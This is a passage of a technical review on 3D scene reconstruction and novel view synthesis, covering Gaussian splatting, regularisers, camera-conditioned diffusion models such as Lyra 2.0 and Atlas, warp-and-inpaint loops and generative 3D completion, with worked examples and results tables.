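Most failures are less complete than the prints. Suppose the program brightened the haze to 0.9 to match the pale wall. The second camera, half a metre to the side, sees the same haze in front of the cupboard, which has a brightness of 0.2. That pixel renders as $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$ instead of 0.2, so the loss penalizes the haze. Every further camera whose rays cross the spot tests the haze against another background. This is why dense coverage removes haze, and why fog and floating fragments remain when photographs are few.

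These tests miss a stray splat 10 cm from one lens, because no other photograph shows that spot. Kerbl and colleagues report that fitting can get stuck with such floaters close to the input cameras. They therefore set all opacities close to zero every 3,000 steps. Further fitting makes the splats needed to reproduce the photographs opaque again, and the program can delete the rest.

Many photographs do not help if every background is the same colour, because white haze in front of a blank white wall looks white from any position. *On the Geometric Accuracy of Implicit and Primitive-based Representations* (De Smijter, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2025) trained models on 100 synthetic images of an extreme case, a spacecraft against black space. Gaussian splatting still produced depth in 15% of the pixels that should have been empty, and K-Planes, a type of radiance field, in 81%. All models started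 from random values, which probably made these errors worse.

In *Mind the Gap*, Jia and Appia (2026) isolated the effect of coverage by training on the same number of photographs while withholding either every eighth photograph or one continuous sector of camera positions. On ten real scenes, and with three splatting programs, views in the missing sector scored 3.2 to 11.1 dB lower than the views withheld at regular intervals. The gap was 5.8 dB, nearly a factor of four in squared error, on the 31 photographs that happened to be in both test sets, so harder pictures alone don't explain it. By varying how freely colour could change with viewing direction, they attributed 38% of the gap to directional colour and the rest to geometry and basic colour.

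### Hand-written regularisers

A regulariser is a penalty $R$ that the programmer adds to the loss, so the program minimises $L_{\text{photo}} + \lambda R$. In Bayesian terms, it is a hand-written prior under which scenes with a large $R$ are improbable. *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2023) lists several for radiance fields. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring points, a sparsity loss penalises filled space, and a distortion loss concentrates the density along each ray in a thin layer.

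Other methods target scenes with few photographs. RegNeRF renders small patches from viewpoints that were not photographed and penalises uneven geometry in them. FreeNeRF withholds fine spatial detail from the network at first and adds it gradually, so that the network learns the coarse shape before it can fit every pixel separately. SparseNeRF uses a network to estimate depth from each photograph, then penalises the scene model when it reverses the order of two points that the network ranked as nearer and farther. Using only the order makes sense because depth estimates from a single image have an ambiguous scale, as Ni, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *G4Splat*.

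None of these methods can determine what is behind the cupboard. Depth ranking compares pixels of the input photographs, and no pixel shows the hidden wall. Depth from triangulated points has the same limit, and *SpaRV* (2026) notes that it becomes sparse wherever matching fails. A frequency limit restricts how quickly detail can appear, whatever the detail is. A smoothness penalty does apply to the hidden wall, but it favours a flat wall over an alcove in every room because an alcove has corners. It also does not constrain colour, so it cannot determine whether a smooth wall has a window or a poster on it.

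Vuong and colleagues compiled results from two earlier papers for several of these methods on DL3DV, a dataset of videos of real places. The results are average PSNR in decibels over 20 scenes.

| Method | 3 photographs | 6 photographs | 9 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splatting, no added penalty | 10.97 | 13.34 | 14.99 |
| RegNeRF (smoothness) | 11.46 | 12.69 | 12.33 |
| FreeNeRF (frequency limits) | 10.91 | 12.13 | 12.85 |
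| DNGaussian (depth) | 11.10 | 12.67 | 13.44 |
| FSGS (depth) | 12.22 | 13.73 | 15.52 |

A PSNR of 10.97 dB corresponds to a typical error of 28% of the full brightness range, and 14.99 dB to 18%. Jia and Appia scored about 12 dB on their scenes by copying the nearest input photograph unchanged. By this measure, reconstructing a scene from three photographs is about as good as copying one of them, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of scenes differ.

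FSGS was the only method to beat plain splatting with three, six and nine photographs, by 1.25 dB with three and about half a decibel with six and nine. Plain splatting improved by 4 dB when given nine photographs instead of three. RegNeRF and FreeNeRF are radiance fields, so comparing them with plain splatting does not isolate the penalty's effect. Vuong and colleagues conclude that such methods improve the geometry but cannot complete what the photographs barely show, so they argue for generative repair.

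### Good renderings, wrong surfaces

These scores compare images, and errors in depth can barely change images taken near the input cameras. Suppose a model puts a wall at 4.4 m instead of 4 m, with colours that match one photograph exactly. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an image taken 5 cm to the side of that photograph would show the wall's texture shifted by $1000 \times 0.05 \times (1/4 - 1/4.4) \approx 1.1$ pixels. Half a metre to the side, the shift would be 11 pixels. On a blank wall, neither shift would be visible. Standard tests withhold every eighth photograph, and on nine of Jia and Appia's scenes this left each test camera an average of 3.7° from its nearest input camera.

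*PLS-GS* (Harikumar, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) compared image scores with geometric accuracy, measured against laser scans, at five large outdoor sites. In one test, two splatting models generated their splats from identical sets of anchor points. On a college site, both had a PSNR of 25.11 dB on withheld photographs, but their Chamfer distances, which measure the average gap between model and scan, were 1.54 m and 0.88 m. The more accurate model was the paper's own, which uses the scan to place its splats and so has an advantage when the same scan serves as ground truth. That advantage does not explain why the PSNR scores were the same despite the 66 cm difference in Chamfer distance.

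Averaged over the five sites, the three models in the main comparison had PSNRs of 27.1, 26.5 and 25.5 dB and Chamfer distances of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.70 m, so the models with better images had less accurate geometry. This is partly due to model size, as the model with the best images had three times as many anchor points as the one with the best geometry.

Image quality and geometric accuracy do not always conflict. When Harikumar and colleagues strengthened the penalty that keeps splats near the scanned surface, the share of splat centres within 33 cm of it rose from 23% to 39%, and PSNR rose slightly. PSNR fell, by about 1 dB, only when a much stronger penalty raised the share to 55%. In *Visual Relocalization from Sparse Views in Aliased and Low-Texture Environments* (2026), adding laser depth improved both images and geometry, whereas another form of supervision improved the images but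 produced the worst Chamfer distance of all the variants.

Dense photographs of small scenes can give accurate surfaces. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (Zieliński, Vykysalý and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 19 tabletop scenes from 274 images each and compares the results with laser scans of the objects. For Gaussian splatting, 40% of the points were within 2 mm of the scanned surface and 75% within 5 mm. The best method, which uses small cubes instead of splats, reached 67% and 89%. The paper reports no image-quality scores, so its results cannot show whether better images went with better surfaces.

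Fitting can also make the geometry worse as the rendered images improve. *Geometry-Preserving in 3D Gaussian Splatting for LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration* (2026) describes this in models that start from laser measurements. If there are too few splats to reproduce a fine texture with colour alone, the program reduces the colour error by reshaping them and moving them away from the measured surface.

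The colour of a pixel on a window comes mostly from what lies behind the glass, but a splat has one opacity, which determines both where the colour comes from and where the surface is. The model must therefore leave out the pane or spoil the view through it. In *Geometry Gaussians*, Zhou, Baieri and Lähner (2026) gave each splat a second opacity that affects only depth and surface direction. The photographs then constrain the colours but no longer the position of the pane, so Zhou and colleagues estimate its position with depth-prediction networks, which they note are least reliable on transparent materials.

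## Generating new views from chosen camera positions

A camera-conditioned diffusion model can generate a view from a new camera position without first fitting a scene model. It takes the input photographs, the camera position for each, and the new position. Zero-1-to-3 (2023) did this for single objects. According to the survey *Advances in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction and View Synthesis* (2025), it started from a text-to-image model and replaced the text input with the change in camera position. ZeroNVS extended the approach to whole scenes, and CAT3D and the later SEVA generate several views together. Many recent systems start from a video model, because footage from a moving camera shows how a scene's appearance changes with viewpoint.

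### One generation, step by step

Suppose the inputs are the two photographs of the room with the cupboard, and the new camera stands beside the cupboard and points at the hidden wall. An encoder network first compresses each photograph into a grid of numbers. NVIDIA's *Lyra 2.0* (Shen, Bahmani and colleagues, 2026) turns an image of 832 by 480 pixels into a grid of 104 by 60 cells with 16 numbers each. The program makes another grid for the new view and fills it with random noise. All the grids and the camera positions then go into a transformer, a network that relates every part of its input to every other part. The transformer predicts how the noisy grid should change. The program takes a small step in that direction and runs the network again, 35 times in Lyra 2.0. The photographs' grids stay free of noise throughout, so the network can use them at every step. A decoder then turns the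 finished grid into pixels.

Attention is the operation that carries content from the photographs to the new view. The network divides the grids into patches and computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for each patch, all of them lists of numbers. Patch $i$ of the new view then receives

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

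where $j$ runs over all the patches and $d$ is the length of a query. A patch on the cupboard gets large weights for the patches of the photographs that show the same part of the cupboard, and takes its colour and texture from them. This is a soft, learned version of the matching in stereo vision. Triangulation, however, calculates where a matched surface must be, whereas a transformer only tends to put it there because its training videos did.

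No patch in either photograph matches the wall behind the cupboard. The attention weights still sum to 1, so the generated patch receives a mixture, mostly from patches the network has learned to treat as relevant, such as those showing the wall on either side. The rest of its content comes from the prior and the starting noise.

### Pose numbers and ray maps

The network needs the new camera position in numerical form. The simplest form is the pose itself, twelve numbers for the camera's rotation and location. MotionCtrl, an early video system, feeds them in as a single list for each frame. The network has to learn from examples how each pixel should move when those numbers change.

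A ray map gives the Plücker coordinates of each pixel's ray. These are six numbers, $(\mathbf{d},\ \mathbf{o}\times\mathbf{d})$, where $\mathbf{o}$ is the camera's location and $\mathbf{d}$ is the ray's direction. For the central pixel of a camera at the origin that points straight ahead, they are $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$. Moving the camera half a metre to the right changes them to $(0,0,1,0,-0.5,0)$. The cross product is the same at every point on the ray, because $(\mathbf{o}+s\mathbf{d})\times\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{o}\times\mathbf{d}$, so the six numbers specify the line of sight exactly but not how far along it the surface lies.

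Either way, the depth remains implicit in the network, and a generated video can place a surface at the wrong distance or follow a somewhat different path from the one requested. Xiong, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *GenNVS*, attribute such errors to weak geometric supervision and expect them on complex paths or paths unlike those in training. A single photograph also does not determine the scene's scale, as in the doll's house example, so an instruction to move by 0.5 has no definite meaning until the unit is defined.

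### A rough point cloud as a guide

*ViewCrafter* (2024) and *GEN3C* (2025) supply the depth explicitly. A separate network estimates a depth $Z$ for each pixel of the photograph. With pixel positions $(u, v)$ measured from the image centre, the program places each pixel in space, moves the resulting point cloud into the new camera's coordinates, and projects it:

$$\mathbf{p} = Z\left(\tfrac{u}{f},\, \tfrac{v}{f},\, 1\right), \qquad \mathbf{p}' = R\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{t}, \qquad (u', v') = f\left(\tfrac{p'_x}{p'_z},\, \tfrac{p'_y}{p'_z}\right).$$

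Here $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ describe the change of camera. The result is a crude picture of the new view, with holes wherever the photograph showed nothing. The video model takes this picture (and, in ViewCrafter, the original photograph) and generates a clean version with the holes filled. The model now receives the camera position as an image, with the visible surfaces already roughly in place.

Points projected into a new view are only as well placed as the depth estimate allows. Suppose the input is the left photograph of the room, the new camera stands half a metre to the right, and the depth network puts the back wall at 5 m instead of 4 m. The wall should shift by 125 pixels between the two positions, but in the point cloud it shifts by only 100, so everything on it lands 25 pixels out of place. The hole beside the cupboard is also too wide, 150 pixels instead of 125, and the video model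 fills it with wall that joins the misplaced part neatly. If the camera moves 2 m, the misplacement grows to 100 pixels. The finished picture may still look right. With one input photograph, the misplaced wall is invented content, because that photograph doesn't determine the wall's depth. If the right-hand photograph were also an input, the same output would be contradicting content.

In *A Single Image and Multimodality Is All You Need*, Javadi, Gau and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by changing only the depth map that GEN3C receives. They gave the system the first frame of each of 26 clips from a driving dataset and had it generate video along the car's recorded path.

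| Source of depth | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Network that estimates depth from the image | 12.36 | 0.580 |
| Radar readings for 0.02% of pixels | 14.26 | 0.444 |
| Laser readings for 0.52% of pixels | 14.69 | 0.423 |

The radar version has 35% less squared error with the same video model. Javadi and colleagues checked both depth maps against laser measurements and found similar average errors, 14.25 for the network and 13.61 for the radar method. The error in the logarithm of depth differed much more, at 2.23 for the network and 0.92 for the radar method. If these are natural logarithms, the typical error fell from a factor of nine to a factor of two and a half. That would fit an image-only depth map with the wrong overall scale, since radar measures scale directly. The radar method also discards points whose depth is too uncertain, so some of the gain may come from leaving those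 points out of the guide.

A scale mismatch puts the camera in the wrong place, so a good image can score badly for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Aligning Misaligned Benchmarks for Single-View Novel View Synthesis* (2026) handles this by rendering ViewCrafter's point cloud from the benchmark's own depth map and target positions, which favours ViewCrafter.

Xiong and colleagues try to improve the guide with GenNVS, which cuts the main objects out of the photograph, generates a complete 3D version of each with a separate model, and fits them into a rough reconstruction of the background. The video model receives renderings of this assembled scene and a mask of the non-empty pixels. The guide has fewer holes than a point cloud, but the object generator invents the back of every object. Their comparison on DL3DV gives each method a single photograph. The rotation error measures the difference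 between the requested camera rotation and the rotation estimated from the generated frames.

| Method | Form of guidance or output | PSNR (dB) | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCtrl | pose numbers | 15.28 | 1.772 |
| CameraCtrl | ray maps | 16.74 | 1.680 |
| ReCamMaster | pose numbers | 17.60 | 1.805 |
| ViewCrafter | point cloud | 18.72 | 1.320 |
| SEVA | ray maps | 19.07 | 1.157 |
| GenNVS | assembled 3D scene | 19.39 | 1.142 |
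| HunyuanWorld-Mirror | splats predicted directly, no diffusion | 17.18 | 1.607 |

ViewCrafter followed the camera better than the three video models that don't use a point cloud. SEVA, which doesn't use one either, did better still, so the form of the camera input alone does not determine how well a system follows the camera. The systems also differ in size and training data. GenNVS led SEVA by only 0.3 dB, and SEVA had the lower error in camera location.

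### Long camera paths

A video model generates a limited number of frames at once, so the system generates the video for a longer camera path in segments, using each one as input for the next. Segments in Lyra 2.0 are 80 frames long, so a walk through a house takes many rounds, and two kinds of error build up.

Drift is the accumulation of small errors from one segment to the next. If each round shrank the scene by 2%, a wall 4 m away would be at 2.7 m after 20 rounds, although no two neighbouring segments would look inconsistent. Drift occurs because the network is trained with real footage as the earlier frames, but in use those frames are its own output, with slight blur, colour shifts and distortions that it has had no practice in correcting.

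Systems that rebuild a point cloud on every round have a further source of drift. *Geometry-as-context* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system estimates depth from the latest image, adds it to the 3D model, renders the view from the next camera position, repairs the rendering, and starts again with the repaired image. A depth error distorts the 3D model, which distorts the next rendering and then the next depth estimate. Training cannot easily remove the error because the depth estimator and the repair model are separate networks, and gradients do not pass back through the steps between them. Hu and colleagues replace the loop with a single video model that alternates between generating depth maps and images, so that one training run covers every step.

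Forgetting happens when the camera returns to a place it showed much earlier. The earlier frames no longer fit into the model's input, so the model generates the place again without them. The space behind a cupboard can be an alcove on the first visit and a flat wall on the second, and although both versions are plausible, at most one is correct.

### How Lyra 2.0 handles drift and forgetting

To counter forgetting, Lyra 2.0 stores a depth map and a thinned-out point cloud for every frame it generates. Before each new segment, the program projects all the stored clouds into the new camera, counts the points that would be visible there, and picks the five frames that together cover most of the new view. Those frames go into the model's input, however old they are.

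The program uses the stored depth only to find frames and to match positions between them. It warps a map of pixel coordinates from each old frame into the new view, and the network adds the result to the queries and keys of attention but not to the values, so depth affects which patches exchange content but not the content itself. Shen and colleagues warp coordinates instead of colours because warped colours contain holes and stretched edges, which a video model tends to reproduce. They also keep each frame's points separate, so that a bad depth estimate in one frame doesn't corrupt a shared model.

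Against drift, they give the network practice with damaged input. In 70% of cases, training blends the encoded earlier frames with noise, as in flow matching, at a random level $t$ between 0 and 0.5. It then removes the noise from the blend $z_t$ in a single step, using the network's predicted velocity $v_\theta$:

$$\tilde z_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t, t).$$

A one-step estimate is close to the average of the images consistent with the noisy input, so $\tilde z_0$ is a slightly degraded copy of the real frames, similar to the model's own output. The target is still the clean frames, so the network learns to produce good frames from imperfect ones. The input also includes the first image at full resolution and a compressed record of recent frames.

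Shen and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested each version on Tanks and Temples, a set of real scenes. Higher is better in every column except the last.

| Version | Subjective quality | Style consistency | Camera control | Reprojection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.35 | 85.07 | 63.87 | 0.069 |
| One shared point cloud | 44.58 | 82.42 | 49.86 | 0.067 |
| No compressed record of recent frames | 45.27 | 80.61 | 62.62 | 0.079 |
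| No training on degraded frames | 47.88 | 77.98 | 53.92 | 0.066 |

Style consistency compares the first and last frames, and reprojection error measures how well points match up across the video after a program estimates its depth. The version without degraded training frames drifted most and followed the camera badly, yet it had the best subjective quality and the lowest reprojection error. Judging these videos by appearance or by agreement between frames would have favoured the wrong version.

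On the same scenes, GEN3C scored higher than Lyra 2.0 on camera control, at 70.91, because its point cloud ties the output closely to the requested positions. However, it scored only 21.75 on subjective quality. Lyra 2.0 gives up some camera accuracy by leaving more of the image to the generative prior.

When the camera returns to a place, stored frames make the new view agree with the earlier one, which may already be wrong. Shen and colleagues also turned the generated videos into scene models and rendered new views from them. On DL3DV, the LPIPS distance from those renderings was 0.381 to the generated video and 0.579 to real footage of the place. A large gap of this kind is unavoidable when starting from a single photograph, and better memory would not close it.

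### Atlas

World Labs' *Atlas*, announced on 1 September 2026, accepts any number of photographs and assigns each one a position in space, forming a collection that World Labs calls a spatial context. The model is a diffusion transformer that generates new images conditioned on the whole collection. It also handles depth maps, so it can output point clouds and splats.

World Labs says of its model that "the more it sees, the less it imagines". In its main demonstration, the model generates an aerial view from one ground-level photograph of a garden. The garden matches the photograph, and the model invents everything around it. When a second photograph shows the cottage next to the garden, the aerial view includes the real cottage but still has an invented house to its left. A third photograph shows the real house, which then replaces the invented one.

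The slogan is true of the unobserved region, which shrinks with every useful photograph. The demonstration could also have measured how accurate the model's guesses were. The model had to invent a house at the second stage, and the third photograph shows the real one, so comparing the two would have given the error. World Labs describes the replacement but does not report this figure. The pictures also do not mark which parts come from photographs and which the model generated, so a viewer who saw only the second stage would have no reason to doubt the house.

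Another demonstration places two unrelated photographs in the same space, and Atlas generates doorways and hallways that join them into a building that does not exist. The model handles this input the same way as two photographs of one real house, so a smooth join is not evidence that the two places are really connected.

World Labs states that Atlas usually reconstructs a scene faithfully from two or three photographs and beats the best specialised reconstruction models. Rubloff notes in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that the company made every published measurement itself, including those of the competing models, and released no paper, model card or code. In one of those measurements, human raters compared videos along chosen camera paths and preferred Atlas to two other video generators, MiniMax H3 in 75% of cases and Seedance 2.5 in 94%. These preferences are weak evidence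 that objects in the videos are positioned as they are in the real scene.

*GroundControl* (2026) adds a satellite image to the ground-level photographs. Its median PSNR gain over SEVA was 0.5 dB on nuScenes and 2.0 dB on Metropolis, two sets of street scenes, but more than a tenth of the nuScenes scenes came out worse. The satellite image may not account for the whole gain, because the two systems also differ in other ways.

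### Networks that predict the new view directly

A feed-forward regressor takes the same inputs but produces the new image in one pass, without noise. Training reduces the difference between that image and a real photograph from the new position. The same inputs always give the same output, and where several views are consistent with the input photographs, the output tends towards the average of those views.

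How this looks depends on the model's design. LVSM outputs the pixels of the new view, so its uncertainty appears as blur. Others, such as pixelSplat and MVSplat, predict splats from the pixels of the input photographs and render those, which can leave blank areas where no photograph showed a surface. In a test in *GroundControl*, one such model, LongLRM, left much of its output blank when given three photographs and a distant new camera. The paper excludes regressors from its main comparison because they don't attempt to fill such regions.

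*The Less You Depend, The More You Learn* (2025) compares the PSNR, in decibels, of several regressors on new views between the input cameras and on views beyond them.

| Method | Between the inputs | Beyond the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| pixelSplat | 25.51 | 21.19 |
| MVSplat | 26.45 | 20.00 |
| NoPoSplat | 25.46 | 22.42 |
| LVSM | 27.60 | 23.80 |
| UP-LVSM (the paper's own) | 28.82 | 23.82 |

LVSM's squared error is 2.4 times as large for views beyond the input cameras as for views between them, and MVSplat's is 4.4 times as large. UP-LVSM improves on LVSM by 1.2 dB between the cameras but by almost nothing beyond them, as one would expect if missing information, rather than network quality, limits accuracy there.

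Generative models do better than regressors on views outside the observed range, but they do not always put things in the right place. *PixGR* (2026), a generative system that also builds a 3D model, reports large gains over regressors on every measure for such views. Earlier generative methods in its comparison improved on the regressors in FID on one of the two datasets. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so it measures plausibility, not agreement with a particular scene. These earlier methods misplaced a sofa, lost the texture of a dustbin and left out a street lamp.

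Recent diffusion models sometimes outperform regressors near the inputs, even though a regressor should have the advantage there because an average has a lower squared error than a sample. *VGGT-Diff* (2026) gave regressors and diffusion models the same six photographs of each scene, then grouped the new views by their distance from the inputs and by whether they were between the cameras or beyond them. On DL3DV, its diffusion model had the best PSNR in five of the six groups. In the remaining group, the nearest views between the cameras, it was 0.02 dB behind SEVA, also a diffusion model. Where the photographs largely determine the new view, sampling adds little error, so a stronger network or better geometric guidance can outweigh the advantage of averaging.

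## Inpainting gaps and completing hidden surfaces

A generated view is a flat picture, so a program also needs the distance to a wall hidden behind a cupboard before it can add that wall to a scene model. Some systems generate the picture and then estimate its depth, while others generate the hidden surfaces directly in three dimensions.

### The warp-and-inpaint loop

Systems that start from pictures use the loop that Hu and colleagues set out to replace, also known as render-refine-repeat. Starting from the left-hand photograph of the room, one round runs as follows:

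1. As with ViewCrafter's point cloud, a network estimates the depth of every pixel, and the program projects the pixels into a camera half a metre to the right.
2. The program looks for pixels where no point landed, here mainly the 125-pixel strip of wall beside the cupboard.
3. A diffusion model fills the strip to match the rest of the picture. This step is called inpainting.
4. The depth network estimates depth for the completed picture.
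5. The program fits the new depth to the old depth where the two overlap, adds the new points to the scene and moves the camera again.

After enough rounds, the camera has passed the cupboard and the whole wall behind it has been filled in. In *Dream-to-Recon*, Wulff, Wimbauer and colleagues (2025) trace this approach from Infinite Nature and Text2Room, which store the scene as a mesh, to later systems that use radiance fields or splats. They note that most of this work aims to produce good new views, which don't need perfect geometry.

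Step 2 can mark visible areas as hidden. This lets the inpainter paint over something the photograph showed, which can produce contradictory content. Wulff and colleagues mark sharp jumps in the old depth map, because gaps open there when the camera moves, and carry the marks into the new view. They also tried optical flow, which tracks pixels between two images, but it marked many visible areas as hidden when the camera moved far.

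### Fitting new depth to old

Many depth networks return depth only up to an unknown scale and an unknown shift. Let $D_{\text{new}}$ be the network's raw output and $D_{\text{old}}$ the depth already in the scene. A program can then look for the scale $s$ and shift $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{overlap}} \left(s\,D_{\text{new}} + b - D_{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

over the pixels that have both depths, and apply the same $s$ and $b$ to the new pixels.

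Suppose the new view shows a flat part of the wall, 4 m away, and the inpainter has painted an alcove next to it. The depth network outputs 2 for the wall and 3 for the far side of the alcove. If the wall is the only overlap, any scale $s$ and shift $b$ with $2s + b = 4$ will fit. The far side is then 6 m away with $s=2$, $b=0$, but 5 m away with $s=1$, $b=2$ and 7 m away with $s=3$, $b=-2$. If the overlap also includes the edge of the cupboard, 2 m away with a raw output of 1, only the first pair fits. A blank wall seen straight on is therefore a bad place for a seam, because it provides only one depth to fit.

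If the program doesn't fit the new depths to the existing ones and they are 3% too large, a wall at 4 m continues at 4.12 m, leaving a 12 cm step at the seam. Blending the two surfaces over the next metre turns the step into a slope of about 7°. A viewer is less likely to notice the slope, but the wall beyond it is still 12 cm too far away.

A single scale and shift cannot remove an error that varies across the image, and such errors bend the wall. Suppose each round adds a metre of wall that turns 1° away from the previous metre. After one round, the end of the wall is 1.7 cm out of place. After ten, the last metre has turned by 10° and its end is 96 cm out of place. If the turns instead went randomly left and right, with a typical size of 1°, the end would still typically be 34 cm out of place. Checking the seams would not reveal the error, because each new piece meets the previous one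 exactly.

Wulff and colleagues use Metric3D, a network that predicts depth in metres, and add each new depth map to the scene directly. This avoids the problem of unknown scale but keeps the network's errors. They merge depth maps by treating a point as empty if it lies in front of the estimated surface in any view that covers it, and as solid only if it lies behind the surface in all of them. A wall with estimates of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2 m therefore ends up at 4.2 m. The rule removes fragments that appear in mid-air in only one view, but extra views can only push a surface back. That can mark solid space as empty, which is more dangerous for a car than the reverse.

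### What the inpainter receives

An inpainter receives the incomplete picture and a mask that marks the gap. Systems built on text-to-image models can also take a text prompt. Wulff and colleagues add the incomplete depth map and a numerical summary of the original photograph, computed by the image network CLIP. This extra input raised the score on new views to 23.4 dB, from 21.3 dB for a version that received only the picture with the gap blacked out. However, they calculated these scores by projecting the completed views back into the original photograph, so the scores cover only surfaces visible in that photograph.

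The inpainter trains on pairs of incomplete and complete images. Wulff and colleagues make these pairs from single photographs by projecting each photograph into a random virtual camera and back again. This removes anything the virtual camera could not see, and the network learns to restore it, with the original photograph as the target. In use, the network fills regions that no photograph shows by continuing the background past the edge of an object in the way backgrounds usually continue. Its loss measures only how well it restored the missing parts of training photographs. The actual wall behind a cupboard in a new scene appears in none of those photographs, so it has no effect on training.

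### Invented geometry as a training target

The loop is too slow to run in a moving car, so Wulff and colleagues use it to prepare training data. For each photograph of a street, they generate several new views, merge the depth maps into a volume of solid and empty space, and train a second network to predict that volume from the photograph in one pass. Where a parked car hides part of the street, the training target depends on what the diffusion model inpainted there.

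The second network also predicts an uncertainty $\omega$ for each point in space. Let $\Theta$ be 1 where the loop made the space solid and 0 where it left it empty, and let $\hat\Theta$ be the network's prediction. One part of the loss adds up

$$\frac{(\Theta - \hat\Theta)^2}{\omega} + \log \omega$$

over all points. For a given error, this expression is smallest when $\omega$ equals the squared error, so the network learns a large $\omega$ where it cannot predict the target from the photograph. Take a point 5 m away behind the cupboard, which is solid if the wall is flat and empty if there is an alcove. If the loop paints an alcove in 40% of such rooms, the best prediction is 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.24. If the loop always paints a flat wall, the best prediction is 1 and the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even if 40% of the real rooms have an alcove. The uncertainty reflects how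 much the invented scenes vary and not how far they are from the real ones.

Wulff and colleagues tested the results against laser scans from a moving car, in a strip of street 8 m wide and 4 to 20 m ahead. The table gives their scores on KITTI-360, a set of driving recordings. The last two columns cover empty space behind the visible surfaces.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Hidden space, accuracy | Hidden space, recall |
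|---|---|---|---|
| Metric3D (visible depth only) | 0.91 | – | – |
| Behind the Scenes | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Know Your Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Dream-to-Recon, merged views | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Dream-to-Recon, trained network | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Metric3D does not predict hidden space, but its overall accuracy is within two points of the best. A single overall score can therefore be a very poor measure of how well a method predicts hidden space.

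Behind the Scenes and Know Your Neighbors learned from several cameras at several moments, so their training images showed some of the space that any one photograph hides. The network trained on invented geometry did about as well, which is good evidence that the diffusion prior suits this task. The task is probably easy, because the space behind a parked car is often more street. Training from single photographs also helps when cars are moving, because all the generated views show the same instant. The trained network scores slightly below the merged views it learned from, but Wulff and colleagues consider it more reliable because it does not reproduce the loop's occasional failures.

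### Whole shapes, generated in 3D

A 3D generator can learn about hidden surfaces directly because it trains on complete 3D models, which include the back of every object. Trellis.2 and SAM 3D are two such generators that work from a single photograph. Trellis.2 starts from noise in a 3D grid, generates a rough pattern of occupied cells, and then adds detailed shape and materials. It would return a complete cupboard, but the cupboard's position, orientation and size would come from the training data rather than the room.

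*GenRecon* (Schmid, von Lützow et al., 2026) extends Trellis.2 to rooms seen in several photographs. It divides the room into overlapping cubes and projects every cell of a cube into each photograph to collect the image features at that spot. If a cell lies on a surface that all the photographs show, its features tend to be similar across them, as in stereo matching. The projection ignores occlusion, so a cell behind a cupboard collects features from the cupboard's front. The model has to fill that cell using the surrounding cells and its prior.

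The program denoises all the cubes together and averages their predictions in the overlaps at each of the 12 steps. This joins the cubes while the shape is still vague, so the program doesn't have to bend finished surfaces into place afterwards. Neighbouring cubes end up consistent with each other, but they can still contain a wall that doesn't match the real one.

Schmid and colleagues train mainly on 5,000 synthetic rooms whose furniture came from an earlier version of Trellis. This geometry is also invented, but unlike in Dream-to-Recon, the training images are rendered from the same rooms, so the target is exactly right for every image, including the hidden parts. The errors come from differences between synthetic and real rooms.

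Versions of the model were tested on pieces of 25 unseen synthetic rooms. The F-score combines the share of generated points within 10 cm of the true surface with the share of true points within 10 cm of the generated surface.

| Version | Photographs | Chamfer distance (m) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellis.2, unchanged | 1 | 0.345 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned on rooms, no projection | 1 | 0.258 | 0.37 |
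| GenRecon | 1 | 0.135 | 0.63 |
| GenRecon | 2 | 0.081 | 0.76 |
| GenRecon | 4 | 0.042 | 0.91 |
| GenRecon | 8 | 0.029 | 0.97 |

The fine-tuned version without projection produced plausible parts of a room in the wrong position. Adding the projection roughly halved the error, and giving the same trained model eight photographs instead of one reduced it by a further factor of 4.6.

On 25 real rooms with eight photographs each, GenRecon's Chamfer distance was 6.9 cm, against 8.2 cm for the best of five other methods. On synthetic rooms it was 6.4 cm against 15.8 cm. The lead may be smaller on real rooms partly because GenRecon's prior comes from synthetic ones. The photographs also seem to have covered more of the real rooms, judging by the more complete surfaces the other methods produced there.

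None of these scores separates surfaces that the photographs show from surfaces they don't. For the real rooms, the scoring program also removes any generated surface more than 15 cm from the laser-scanned surfaces. If the model put a flat wall 2 m in front of a real alcove, the program would delete the wall before scoring and penalize only the missing alcove. Schmid and colleagues concede that the prior occasionally invents content where the photographs give weak evidence, but they judge that the gain in completeness far outweighs this.

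### Several surfaces along each ray

*World Tracing* (Zhang, El Banani and colleagues, 2026) generates hidden surfaces from one photograph while keeping them aligned with its pixels. For each pixel, a diffusion model generates six points, ordered by distance along the pixel's ray. A ray through the middle of a cupboard would meet its front at 2 m, its back at 2.5 m, and then a wall at 4 m or 6 m. When a ray meets fewer than six surfaces, the remaining points repeat the last surface point.

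The repetition solves a training problem. If a network must also predict whether each layer exists, it can guess that the deep layers are absent and nearly always be right. In the training images of objects, the first layer covers 8.1% of the pixels on average and the sixth only 0.6%. *LaRI*, an earlier method that predicts such layers in one pass without diffusion, also predicts whether each layer exists, and Zhang and colleagues report that it often loses everything after the first few layers. They also find that it makes hidden backs smooth, with little detail, which they attribute to averaging over the possible shapes.

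The training targets come from 3D models, where a program can render the second surface by ignoring the first. A depth camera records only the first surface, so the depth recordings of real places that Zhang and colleagues added could correct only the first layer. Average relative depth error on visible surfaces in real photographs fell by 4 to 13%, but the training targets for hidden layers still came entirely from 3D models.

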